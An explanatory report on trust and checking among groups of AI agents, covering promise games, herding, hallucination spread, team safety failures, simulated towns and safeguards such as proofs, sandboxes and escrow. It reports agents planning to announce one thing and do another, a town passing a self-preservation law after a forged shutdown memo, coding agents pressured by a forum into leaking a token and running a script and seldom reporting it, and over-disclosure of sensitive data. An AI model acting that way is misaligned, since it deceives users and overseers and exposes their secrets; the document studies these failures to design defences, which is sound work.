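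No model was consistently honest or dishonest. GPT-5.2 broke its word 97% of the time in the Diner's Dilemma, where agents split a restaurant bill equally and each can order a cheap or an expensive meal. It broke its word 15% of the time in a game where everyone's reward depended on the least effort anyone made. Claude's rate ranged from 0% to 62%, and Llama's from 10% to 99%.

In the games where agents broke the most promises, more than 90% of the broken promises matched a private plan to announce one thing and do another. But in a game where at least one agent had to volunteer to take a loss, GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5% of its broken promises, so it mostly changed its choice after hearing the others. The written plans may not reflect what drives a model's choices.

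Agents don't always harm their partners when they break a promise. In all-Llama groups, agents usually announced that they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one. This earned each of them 2.99 per round, compared with 2.00 for GPT-5.2 agents, who all ordered the expensive meal.

In the Diner's Dilemma, one Llama agent grouped with four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 per round, while the others earned 2.37. With four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. The gap lasted all ten rounds, although Llama could see what the others had done. It did even worse when it announced last, after hearing all the other announcements.

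Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treated announcements as commitments while the other models treated them as empty talk. But Llama also ordered the cheap meal among copies of itself, even though most of them had announced the expensive one, so it may have cooperated regardless of what the others announced. If so, this is a case of what Perret and colleagues warned about, mistaking cooperation for trust.

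### Training agents to weigh a record

Llama's losses raise the question of whether training can teach a model to use its partners' records. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) first tested ordinary training, in which a small model was rewarded for correct answers to maths or programming questions. Before answering, the model saw the answers of two other agents, one of which had always been right in the previous five rounds and the other always wrong.

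They then reversed the two agents, so the one with the good record was wrong and the other was right. When agents showed their reasoning, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B on maths questions fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%, much less than it should have if the model had relied on the record. It had learned to judge the answers themselves and mostly ignored the record. When both agents were wrong, its accuracy fell to 48.7%, below the 64.9% it achieved after training to work alone.

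Zhou and colleagues propose a method that makes the model assess the agents' earlier performance before it receives their new answers. In the first stage, the model receives only the earlier rounds, describes each agent's reliability and names the most reliable one. In the second, it receives this description, the new question and the new answers, but not the earlier rounds. Training rewards the model separately for naming the right agent and for giving the right final answer.

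This raised accuracy from 86.5% to 100% on both the maths and programming questions. When agents gave only their answers, accuracy rose from 73.0% to 81.1% in maths and from 75.7% to 89.2% in programming. Adding the reward for naming the right agent without separating the stages made the model worse, because it learned to pick that agent using clues from the current answers.

The main tests used four other agents and harder questions. On a set of 40 science questions where agents gave only their answers, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model scored 42.5% without records and 70.0% with the two-stage method. Larger models used the two stages without extra training. When three of the four agents gave deliberately wrong answers, the method raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on these questions from 90% to 100%, a difference of only four answers. The method also sometimes lowered scores. Gemini 3 Flash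 fell from 92.5% to 85% when the other agents were ordinary models trying to answer correctly.

An agent that relies on a supplier's record is vulnerable if a reliable supplier becomes unreliable. With the two-stage method, swapping the good and bad agents cut Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy by more than 40 points. A supplier could exploit this by building trust before it cheats. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the risk but did not test a supplier whose reliability changes gradually or one that waits for the best moment to cheat.

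### What trust games can miss

In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues argue that questionnaires and classical trust games can hide more serious weaknesses. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, each in conversation with another copy of itself. One agent first built trust through small talk, or the instructions described it as, for example, a long-time collaborator. They then measured the other agent's trust with a questionnaire, with investment games with stakes of up to $100,000, and by trying to change its mind about a contested question.

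Small talk made the models much easier to persuade with the same argument. On one set of contested questions, it raised the share of changed answers by 16–18 points on average across the models. In the investment games with the highest stakes, it changed the amount invested by between −10 and +6 points. An operator who looked only at the investments could easily underestimate how much small talk influences the model.

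Results from one version of a game may not apply to another version with the same payoffs. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) reworded seven standard economic tasks, including a trust game, without changing the payoffs. They used a model's choices under some wordings to predict its choices under another. These predictions were often worse than ones based on the new wording itself. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was more consistent than the others.

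Results may not carry over to newer models either. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models from seven developers on 38 games and found that cooperation varied by developer and model generation. Results from games with people can also depend on the rules. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) notes that people give a stranger less when dividing money if the rules also let them take some of the stranger's money.

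The persuasion test that Buyl and colleagues used was also unrealistic. Many of the questions had no clear answer, the agent lost nothing by changing its mind, and it had no record of its partner's reliability. Across the 24 ways of building trust, the correlations between investment and persuasion ranged from −0.04 to −0.26. These are too weak to distinguish from no relationship, so they don't show that higher investment goes with less persuasion. The two tests probably measure different things, so an operator needs a test of the behaviour that matters for its own use. For an agent that receives unverified outputs, that behaviour is whether it pays for a check, and both Chen and Chu and Huang measure it directly.

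Simple games are also better at revealing faults than at ruling them out. A model that buys a test when no result could change its decision has clearly made a mistake, which a messier task might have hidden. But Chu and Huang told the models the costs and probabilities, which a coding agent has to estimate. A model that made every choice correctly in their scenarios could still misjudge how often a stranger's patches are bad, or skip a test because the stranger seemed friendly.

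## How unchecked outputs spread errors through groups of agents

The thresholds worked out earlier account only for a bad patch's effect on the agent that merges it, not on other agents that build on the same library. An agent can therefore be right to skip a check for its own purposes and still leave the group worse off.

Suppose a supplier is right 97% of the time, a bad patch loses the coding agent 40 units, and a check uses 2. Merging without a check loses the agent 1.2 units on average, so it should skip the check. If nine other agents use the library and would each lose 40 units too, the average loss to all ten is 12, six times what one check uses. Yet none of them has a reason to run the check, because each expects to lose only 1.2. If all ten checked separately, they would use 20 units, more than the loss they would prevent. The group does best with one good check before the patch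 goes into the library.

Errors also become harder to recognise as they pass between agents. A research agent may report a figure as a rough estimate, a writing agent may leave out the caveat, and a third agent may cite the figure as established. An agent that later finds the figure in two documents may take this as confirmation, even though both rely on the same estimate.

### Why five agreeing agents may count as one

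Suppose a patch is as likely to be good as bad, and the coding agent asks five reviewers to check it. Each judges patches correctly 80% of the time. If the reviewers work independently, each approval multiplies the odds that the patch is good by 0.8/0.2, or 4. Five approvals make the odds 1,024 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. But if all five relied on the same test report, their approvals count as only one, and the odds are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

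The agent often won't know which case it is in. The table shows how the probability falls as a shared source becomes more likely.

| Chance that the five reviewers share one source | Probability that the patch is good after five approvals |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 94.9% |
| 50% | 84.9% |
| 100% | 80.0% |

With the usual benefit of 10, loss of 40 and penalty of 2 for checking, the agent can stop checking once it is 95% sure the patch is good. A 10% chance that the reviewers share a source is therefore enough to make its own test worthwhile. More approvals of the same kind can even lower the probability that the patch is good. If there is a 10% chance that fifty reviewers share a source and all fifty approve, that probability is only about 80%. Independent reviewers who are each wrong a fifth of the time would almost never all agree, so their agreement is evidence of a shared source.

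When the five reviewers share a source, a sixth that uses a different source provides as much evidence as all five together. Its approval would raise the probability from 80% to 94%, and its rejection would bring it back to 50%.

Agents can share an error because they run on the same model. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which agents running on the same model often made the same choices without needing to. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. When a group was free to build anything impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures. In another experiment, agents sent 2.4 million job requests to a shared queue in one run, and the system accepted 117. Anthropic expects more variety outside the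 laboratory, where agents have different histories and run on different models.

Even when agents use different models, their judgments can stop being independent if they see each other's verdicts. Suppose reviewers test a patch one after another, and each sees the earlier verdicts but not the test results behind them. If the first two approve, the third should approve even if its own test fails, because two favourable results outweigh one unfavourable one. Every later reviewer should do the same, so a hundred approvals may rest on only two tests.

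This is *herding*, and it can happen even when every reviewer reasons well. If each test is right 80% of the time and reviewers follow their own test when the evidence is balanced, the herd settles on the wrong verdict about 6% of the time, however many reviewers join. A majority vote among just five independent reviewers is wrong about as often, and a majority vote among a hundred would almost never be wrong. Reviewers could avoid the problem by publishing their test results along with their verdicts.

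### When one false claim leads to another

Epidemiologists describe how fast a disease spreads by its *reproduction number*, the average number of people one infected person infects. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) applies the idea to hallucinations, which are false and unsupported statements that a language model presents as fact. In the paper's model, a group of agents answers the same question over several rounds, and each agent reads its neighbours' previous answers before writing its next one.

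An agent is more likely to adopt a claim it reads if the source is confident or central in the network, and less likely if the two agents' answers differ widely in meaning. The reproduction number estimates how many further false claims one false claim produces. Jamshidi calculates it by adding up each agent's probabilities of adopting a claim from each of its neighbours, then averaging the totals over the group. Errors multiply from round to round if the number is above 1, and each chain of errors eventually dies out if it is below 1.

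The number of other agents each agent reads therefore matters as much as how readily it accepts false claims. In a group of six where every agent reads all the others, errors multiply if each agent adopts more than 20% of the false claims it reads. If each agent reads only two others, the threshold is 50%.

False claims can still do considerable harm when each one leads to fewer than one more on average. At an average of 0.81, a new false claim leads to about five in total, including itself, before the chain ends. Agents also keep making new errors of their own. In a network with a few very well-connected agents, those agents can keep false claims in circulation even when the average is below 1.

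Checking lowers the reproduction number by stopping some false claims before an agent adopts them. If agents check a share *m* of the claims they read, and each check catches a share *d* of the false ones, the reproduction number is multiplied by 1 − *md*. Agents can bring a reproduction number of 1.08 below 1 by stopping about 7.4% of false claims. With a check that catches 40% of the false claims it is run on, they could do this by checking less than a fifth of all claims. Such a check was seldom worth running for a single agent, but it could keep errors from multiplying in a group. At a reproduction number of 1.32, agents would have to run it on about 61% of claims.

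Jamshidi tested a defence on groups of six agents that ran on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. They answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds. The defence checked claims against outside evidence, gave less weight to agents that had made false claims, and excluded agents whose share of false claims was too high. It reduced the share of false claims from 11.8% to 7.2% and the reproduction number from 1.08 to 0.81. Checking claims reduced the share to 8.9% when used alone, a larger reduction than from either of the other two measures. The full defence made each question about 17% more expensive.

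Adding agents or rounds of discussion gave errors more chances to spread. Without the defence, the reproduction number rose from 0.89 with three agents to 1.31 with twelve, and from 0.78 after one round to 1.32 after ten.

Jamshidi then changed some of the checker's decisions at random to see how good the checks had to be.

| Decisions changed at random | Share of claims that were false | Reproduction number |
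|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2% | 0.81 |
| 10% | 8.6% | 0.89 |
| 20% | 10.1% | 0.97 |
| 30% | 11.9% | 1.07 |
| 40% | 14.2% | 1.18 |
| No defence at all | 11.8% | 1.08 |

When the checker's error rate was 30%, the defence did not help, and at 40% it left the group worse off. A checker that is often wrong endorses false claims and takes influence away from agents that were right. The checker Jamshidi used was well within the safe range. It agreed with human annotators on 93% of a sample of 1,000 claims.

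The exact figures deserve some caution because they are inconsistent. For groups that nobody attacked, Jamshidi reports a reproduction number of 0.34 in one place and 0.04 in another. Jamshidi also reports 0.34 for an agent working alone, which has no other agent to pass an error to. The headline value of 1.08 matches the results for groups under attack. Both values for unattacked groups are far below 1, so the experiment gives little reason to think that ordinary mistakes multiply in a group of six, though it does suggest that planted errors can. The number was highest, at 1.21, when the checker was biased toward accepting false claims.

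The formula for adopting a claim also does not depend on whether the claim is true, so agents that adopt claims less readily will pass on fewer corrections as well as fewer errors.

### Pooling scattered information

Anthropic tested how well groups of agents use a correction that only one member can supply. Four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates or two properties, and then voted. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also knew facts the others didn't, and together these showed that the other option was better.

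Groups of Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model in the test, chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17–36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Tossing a coin would have been right half the time, so discussion led most of these groups to the worse option. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) found a similar gap in 65 tasks of this kind. Across 15 models, groups were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the information.

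Anthropic compares the result to research on human groups, whose discussions tend to settle on what everyone already knows. Members either don't share facts that only they know or drop them once the others seem to agree. This is another case of false confirmation, in which one fact seems four times as well supported because four agents mention it.

However, an agent that gives more weight to a lone dissenter is easier to deceive. In a second experiment, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody warned the agent, but it could notice contradictions because the reports overlapped. Mythos 5 made about 85% of its route decisions correctly even as the lies became more frequent, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

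Anthropic concludes that no single level of suspicion can fix both problems. A more suspicious group is harder to manipulate but will also ignore the one member who knows better. Suppose nine out of ten lone dissenters have a decisive fact and the tenth is lying. A group that ignores them all is wrong nine times, and a group that believes them all is wrong once. If only one in ten is honest, these results are reversed. The group can avoid this tradeoff only by judging each case separately, for example by checking the dissenter's fact.

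Anthropic inferred the trade-off from two separate experiments. It did not make a model more suspicious and measure how much useful dissent was lost. Mythos 5 did very well in both tests, which suggests that better judgement can improve results on both at once.

Groups do better where agents don't need each other's results. Anthropic had 45 agents running on Mythos Preview, an earlier model, look for security flaws in 15 software projects. They shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and another agent made the final decisions. The group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working alone found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the group's finds were in code that the lone agents weren't asked to search, and in the code both searched, the two methods were about equally efficient. An agent that missed a flaw did not undermine the others' work.

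### When every agent leaves the check to another

If any one of several agents can run a check that benefits them all, each has a reason to leave it to the others. Suppose an unchecked patch lowers each agent's payoff by 20 on average, and running a check lowers the checker's payoff by 2. An agent on its own always checks. With two or more agents, there is an equilibrium in which each checks at random, with a probability such that none would gain by checking more or less often. The probability that nobody checks then rises with the number of agents, from 1% with two to 5.6% with five and 7.7% with ten.

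That calculation assumes selfish agents, but the same failure occurs in teams with a common goal. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams running on the same model. Each had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how to balance them. In the teams, a manager divided the program into eight parts and gave each to a different agent.

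With Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than single agents' programs did. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for the older Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. How a model behaved on its own, or in a team on one task, therefore poorly predicted how its teams would do on another task.

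Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group feels less need to act because others could. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did all three less often. They usually kept to their own part, and when they noticed harm they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else. Averaged across the models, at least one agent noticed harm in only 27% of team runs.

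On the sepsis task, these behaviours accounted for 84% of a single agent's average lead over a team, which shrank from 24 points to 4 after adjusting for them statistically. The researchers did not assign the behaviours at random, so this doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap. On the news task, they accounted for only 16% of the gap, which could have been due to chance.

The table shows how many points higher each arrangement scored than an ordinary team, averaged over the five models. In the first task, the score is the share of sepsis cases caught, and in the second, it is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

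| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. The manager wrote the safety document before dividing up the work. The document seems to have made agents' decisions more cautious, though it did not make them test more. Combining the safety lead with the document was the most reliable remedy, although it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6 on the news task. It also gives one agent wide permissions, which is a risk if that agent goes wrong.

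Reviews did not reliably help, whether they came from separate reviewers, fellow coders, or the manager, even when the instructions told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole program. Telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap on the sepsis task either. Every reviewer can therefore approve a program that nobody has tested as a whole.

The scores partly measure priorities, since a program that treated every patient would catch every case of sepsis, but at enormous expense. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent's balance as the target because it reflects how the model chooses when it sees the whole problem. They tested only Claude models, so teams running on other models or a mixture may behave differently.

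### A forged memo in simulated towns

The start-up Emergence AI watched groups of agents over a much longer period. According to Inc. Russia, it built eight virtual towns, each with ten agents that earned money, voted on laws and remembered past events. Seven of the towns each ran on a single model, and the eighth ran on a mixture. Most towns ran for 16 days, but the one using Grok 4.3 ended on the fourth day, when its agents ran out of energy.

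Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, counts seven towns, probably because it leaves out the mixed one. Techno-Science counts all eight towns, with 80 agents, and reports that no town resisted every attack. But the Grok town had shut down before the most relevant test, so at most seven towns and 70 agents took part.

On the tenth day, every agent received a forged memo that appeared to come from the town's administrator. It claimed that people were preparing a law that would shut down advanced AI systems, including the town itself. No town checked the claim before its agents began acting on it. Within 78 minutes, the Gemini town passed a law to preserve its legacy. Over the next five days, it approved several changes to its constitution and abolished its central bank.

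Some agents in the DeepSeek town checked the claim and published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but the false version continued to circulate. Agents in the Claude town took two days to publish a correction, and by then they had built other ideas on the false claim. A correction has to reach everything agents have built on an error, and agents that have already acted on it can't always undo what they did.

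Stored errors can also return later. In an earlier test, agents in all seven towns still running recognised malicious content and warned each other about it. Some still kept using it or saved it to memory as useful information, and one agent returned to it about 46 hours after the attack had ended. A check immediately after the attack could have missed this danger. False information can also persist without an attacker. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents kept misinformation they had met and passed it on, although no member of the group was malicious.

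Only one single-model town ran on each model, so the differences in speed may reflect chance more than the models. The memo also reached all the agents at once, apparently from an authority. The test therefore shows more about how a group responds to a shared false source than about how fast an error spreads from one agent to the next.

### Help from a forum of strangers

In a preliminary test sponsored by the nonprofit AI Alignment Foundation, the company AE Studio examined whether a group of unfamiliar agents could persuade a coding agent to break its instructions. Coding agents running on nine models had to repair a faulty pricing service and keep an access token secret. They could get help from a forum of 24 other agents, which asked for the token and asked them to run a script first.

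In 181 trials, the coding agents revealed the token 15% of the time and ran the script 24% of the time, according to TechRadar's *I would imagine this being a problem not only for secret keys*. On an ordinary help forum, the figures were 2% and 0%. Neither TechRadar nor Head Topics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* makes clear whether the ordinary forum asked for the token or offered a script. If it didn't, the agents there had no script to run, and the comparison doesn't show whether a crowd is more persuasive than one stranger making the same request. The 24% is troubling either way, because running a stranger's script unchecked is about as risky as reliance can be.

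Some other totals in the press reports don't fit 181 trials. TechRadar mentions 43 agents that gave up the token and 117 cases of an agent running the script, but 15% of 181 is about 27 and 24% is about 43. The larger totals probably cover additional runs. GPT-6.1 Sol, which refused every request, had 50 trials, far more than an equal share of 181 among nine models.

In the larger totals, agents seldom reported what they had done unless asked. Only 8 of the 43 agents that gave up the token told their users unprompted, but all 43 admitted it when asked directly. In the 117 cases involving the script, agents volunteered the information in 15 and admitted it when asked in 109. An agent that receives work from another could therefore learn a good deal by asking whether the other agent ran any outside code. This check is easy, but here it has worked only on agents that others had persuaded, and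 an agent that meant to deceive would have reason to lie.

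## Making outputs cheaper to check and errors cheaper to bear

Designers can give an agent better safeguards than another agent's word. If checking an output costs *c* and acting on a bad one loses *l*, the agent can stop checking a supplier once its reliability reaches 1 − *c*/*l*. Reducing *c* raises this threshold, so it becomes worthwhile to check more suppliers, while reducing *l* lowers it, so the agent can safely use more work unchecked. Deposits and withheld payments discourage bad work by making it less profitable for the supplier.

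### Tests that come with the code

A supplier that sends tests with its patch saves the coding agent the work of writing them. The agent still has to run the tests itself, and passing them shows only that the patch does what they check.

*Done, But Still Working* (2026) measures how reliable a pass is when an agent tests its own work, using 893 runs in which Qwen3.6-27B wrote a patch that passed its own test. In 52% of the runs, the model had tested the right part of the software, meaning the file that also held the hidden tests used for grading. In those runs, its patch passed the hidden tests 72% of the time. With the usual benefit of 10 for a good patch and loss of 40 for a bad one, merging these patches unchecked would lose an average of 4 each, so a coding agent would still need a check of its own.

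Passing every test may also not be enough. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the software's maintainers would reject about half of the agent-written patches that passed a standard benchmark's tests. The patches came from agents of mid-2024 to late 2025 that could not respond to feedback, so current agents may do better. One reason for such gaps is that a patch can break an unwritten rule. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) recommends recording each such rule with a test when an expert spots a violation, so that the same mistake can't get through again.

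Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that tests submitted with a change are often too strict, because their authors wrote them to confirm one solution. A deceitful supplier can also choose tests that miss the fault in its work. The coding agent can guard against this by adding a few tests that the supplier hasn't seen.

### Citations and proofs

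A citation lets an agent check a factual claim by reading one passage instead of repeating the research. By opening the source, the agent can learn whether it exists and supports the claim, but not whether it is right or what the supplier left out. Citations also help with correlated errors, because an agent that traces two reports to the same rough estimate can count them as one piece of evidence. Some designers propose keeping records of sources on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite. But *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cautions that a blockchain can't determine whether the information is true or an agent's reasoning is correct.

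A formal proof gives much stronger evidence. It is a mathematical argument in a language precise enough for a small program to check every step. Finding a proof can take a lot of work, but checking it is usually quick, so most of the effort falls on the supplier. However, the statement it proves may omit an important requirement. Suppose a supplier proves that its sorting function always returns a list in the right order. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies that statement too, unless the statement also requires the output to contain the same items as the input.

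In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), a client and a supplier agree on a formal contract, and the supplier's agent works inside a sealed environment called the Airlock. Before each action, the agent must prove that the action complies with the contract, and the Airlock blocks the action if the proof fails.

In their example, a travel agency's agent arranges a three-night trip and a visa for a family. It may commit at most €2,000, book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and send the family's passport only to the consulate. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission, but the hotel is rated 5, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock blocks the booking. Later, a malicious email tells the agent to send the passport to another address, and the Airlock blocks that too. The Airlock doesn't need to detect either the conflict of interest or the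 attack. Once the agent proves that it has confirmed the bookings and obtained the visa, the Airlock pays the agency its €300 fee without asking the family.

The family no longer has to trust the agency's agent, but it must trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the description of what each tool does. It must also accept the hotel ratings, which come from a language model both sides chose in advance. As Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge, enforcement can't fix a contract whose terms are wrong.

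Many tasks are too vague to verify with a proof or a test. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests dividing such a task into parts until someone can check the result of each one. This makes each check easier but doesn't check the whole, which was the weakness of the teams in Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis experiment.

### Records of who made an output and how

Other kinds of evidence describe an output's origin instead of its quality. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, discuss several of them.

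| Record | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | The holder of a particular key signed the output, and nobody has altered it since | Whether the output is right, and whether someone stole the key or manipulated the agent |
| Credential | A third party vouched for the supplier | Whether the third party was careful, and whether the supplier has changed since |
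| Hardware attestation | A particular program ran in a protected part of a computer chip | Whether the program does good work, and whether the chip has flaws |
| Tamper-evident log | Nobody has changed the entries | What the supplier never entered |

These records can still make checking easier. A signature shows who is responsible for a bad patch, and an attestation would expose a company that secretly substituted a cheaper model. For chains of agents, *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes that each agent check the work it receives and pass on a signed statement saying so. The last agent can then read the statements instead of redoing every check. But this approach relies on every earlier agent's ability to recognise bad work, and an agent can sign without having checked carefully.

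### Limiting the damage

How much harm a bad patch does depends on where it runs. Suppose the coding agent first gives the new version to 5% of users and can restore the old one if something breaks. If the fault always shows up during this trial, the loss falls from 40 units to about 2. A separate check that uses 2 units is then never worth running, and merging the patch is better than declining it if the supplier is right more than about 17% of the time.

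Some harm, such as a leaked password or a completed payment, can't be undone. A trial also doesn't protect against a fault that stays hidden until the trial ends. Narrow permissions help in these cases because they don't depend on anyone noticing the problem in time. If an agent has to run a stranger's script, it can use a sandbox that contains no passwords or access tokens, so the script has none to steal.

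*Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends giving agents standing permissions only for routine, reversible work. For high-stakes work, an agent would get access only when needed and only until the task ends. An agent that delegates part of a task would pass on only the permissions for that part. A sudden drop in an agent's reputation would cancel its permissions along the whole delegation chain.

A spending cap of $100 per payment still lets an agent lose $1,000 in ten payments, so the agent also needs a limit on its total spending, like the travel budget in the Airlock example. If each new supplier has its own cap, a supplier can raise the total it can receive by registering several identities.

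Hu and Rong note that tight limits also make agents less useful and that sandboxes can have flaws. A sandbox also cannot stop harm that travels through a permitted channel, such as a wrong figure in a report.

### When trust brings more access

Operators often give a supplier more access as it builds a good record, which can cancel out the benefit of its reliability. Suppose a supplier's reliability rises from 90% to 97%. If an error would cause a loss of 40, the coding agent can stop checking the supplier's outputs. But if the agent also gives the supplier access that raises the possible loss to 400, the reliability needed to skip checks rises to 99.5%, and the agent should keep checking every output.

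In *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) describe a related problem they call the *trust-vulnerability paradox*, in which trust between agents helps them work together but also leads them to reveal and permit too much. In their experiment, one agent held sensitive information and another asked for help with a task. For example, a project manager's agent might ask for the total of a team's salaries. The agent holding the salaries should give only the total, but it might also reveal names and individual salaries.

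The researchers set the first agent's trust in the other to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and ran 1,488 conversations across 19 scenarios. The table shows how often the agent revealed more than the task required when the researchers used AgentScope, their main software for running the agents.

| Model | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
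| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

Part of this increase was built into the experiment, because a higher trust setting made the agent less strict about refusing requests and more inclined to add detail. The evidence that trust helped with the tasks is also weak. For Llama, Xu and colleagues quote the same three numbers as success rates and over-exposure rates, and they refer to the over-exposure chart for the success rates. The experiment therefore shows that loosening an agent's rules about disclosure leads to leaks, but not how much more useful work the agent does as a result.

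Two defences reduced leaks at high trust. Dividing the sensitive information among several agents cut Llama's rate from 71% to 38%, and adding a guardian agent to review disclosures cut it to 36%. But at low trust, dividing the information raised Llama's rate from 5% to 15%, and adding the guardian agent raised it to 9%. Xu and colleagues attribute the first increase to the extra messages the agents had to exchange, which their strict measure counted as slight exposure.

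### Permissions that depend on several kinds of trust

Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, propose a way to stop an agent from gaining access just by being agreeable. They score each agent on five layers of trust:

- *epistemic*: whether its claims are right and its confidence is justified;
- *behavioural*: whether it cooperates;
- *role*: whether it keeps to its assigned job;
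- *social*: whether it is accountable to other agents;
- *institutional*: whether it follows the rules of the system.

Each layer's score is the number of checks passed divided by the sum of that number and three times the number failed. Older results gradually count for less. An agent that passes 90% of its checks settles at a score of 0.75, and one that passes 30% settles at about 0.13.

A low score in one layer also reduces the scores of layers that depend on it. If the behavioural layer depends on the epistemic layer with a strength of 0.5, an epistemic score of 0.13 reduces the behavioural score by 44%.

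The system then combines the five scores using an average that gives most weight to the lowest. If the epistemic score were 0.13 and the other four were perfect, the overall score would be about 0.16, compared with 0.83 for an ordinary average. An agent gets a permission only if its overall score reaches that permission's threshold and each required layer's score reaches its own. The system repeats this calculation at every step, so an agent loses permissions when its scores fall below the thresholds.

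Nipu and colleagues tested the rule in a numerical simulation of one agent, without a language model. For 80 steps, the agent passed about 90% of its checks in every layer. Its epistemic pass rate then fell to 30%, while it stayed as agreeable as before. Over 400 runs, the system withdrew the agent's high-risk permission an average of 3.1 steps after the drop, whereas a rule based only on behaviour would never have withdrawn it.

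Such a fast response probably means the system would also penalize honest agents. With these settings, three steps at the lower pass rate reduce the epistemic score only from 0.75 to about 0.68, so the overall score was probably close to the threshold of 0.55 before anything went wrong. An honest agent that failed two of three checks by chance would lose about as much. Nipu and colleagues don't report how often honest agents would lose their permissions.

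The rule also assumes that every layer has an informative check. If nobody can tell good work from bad, as with some credence goods, the epistemic score can't respond to bad work. A supplier that does everything properly until its one harmful act would pass every check beforehand, and withdrawing its permissions afterwards would limit only what it can do next.

### Deposits and escrow

In *escrow*, a third party holds the supplier's payment until the work passes inspection or a deadline for complaints expires. The supplier may also have to put down a deposit. Let *w* be the payment, *B* the deposit and *k* what the supplier saves by cutting corners. Let *d* now be the overall probability that someone detects the bad work, including the chance that nobody checks it. A supplier that cheats gains *k* but loses *d*(*w* + *B*) on average, so cheating doesn't pay if

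*d*(*w* + *B*) > *k*.

With a payment of 10 and a saving of 2, as in the inspection game, the necessary deposit depends on the detection rate.

| Detection rate *d* | Deposit needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|
| More than 20% | None |
| 10% | More than 10 |
| 5% | More than 30 |
| 1% | More than 190 |
| 0% | No deposit is enough |

If *d* is zero, the left side of the condition is zero however large the deposit is, so a deposit can replace some checks but not all of them. The detection rate can also differ between kinds of cheating. In *AgentCity* (2026), a proposed system for governing agent markets, the chance of detecting an agent that manipulates the timing of its work is about zero at the weakest level of checking and 67% at the next, so the same deposit can't be right for both levels.

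It takes a much larger deposit to deter sabotage than to deter laziness. If an attacker pays the supplier 100 to plant a flaw, and the flaw has a 5% chance of being detected, the deposit has to exceed 2,030.

Escrow alone protects only the fee. Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, give the example of an agent that charges $2 to exchange $10 into Canadian dollars. Holding back the $2 doesn't recover the user's $10 if it disappears. They propose adding an underwriter that charges the user a $0.20 premium, requires a $1 deposit from the agent, and repays the user if the exchange fails in a way the policy covers. A bad patch creates the same problem because the harm to the library can far exceed the patch's price.

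Deposits also make it harder for honest newcomers without money to enter a market. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, avoid most of this problem by using a supplier's unpaid earnings as its deposit. In their proposed market, people use their own computers to run AI models for strangers. The market holds each payment for seven days and audits random jobs by running them again. A supplier that fails an audit loses all its unpaid earnings.

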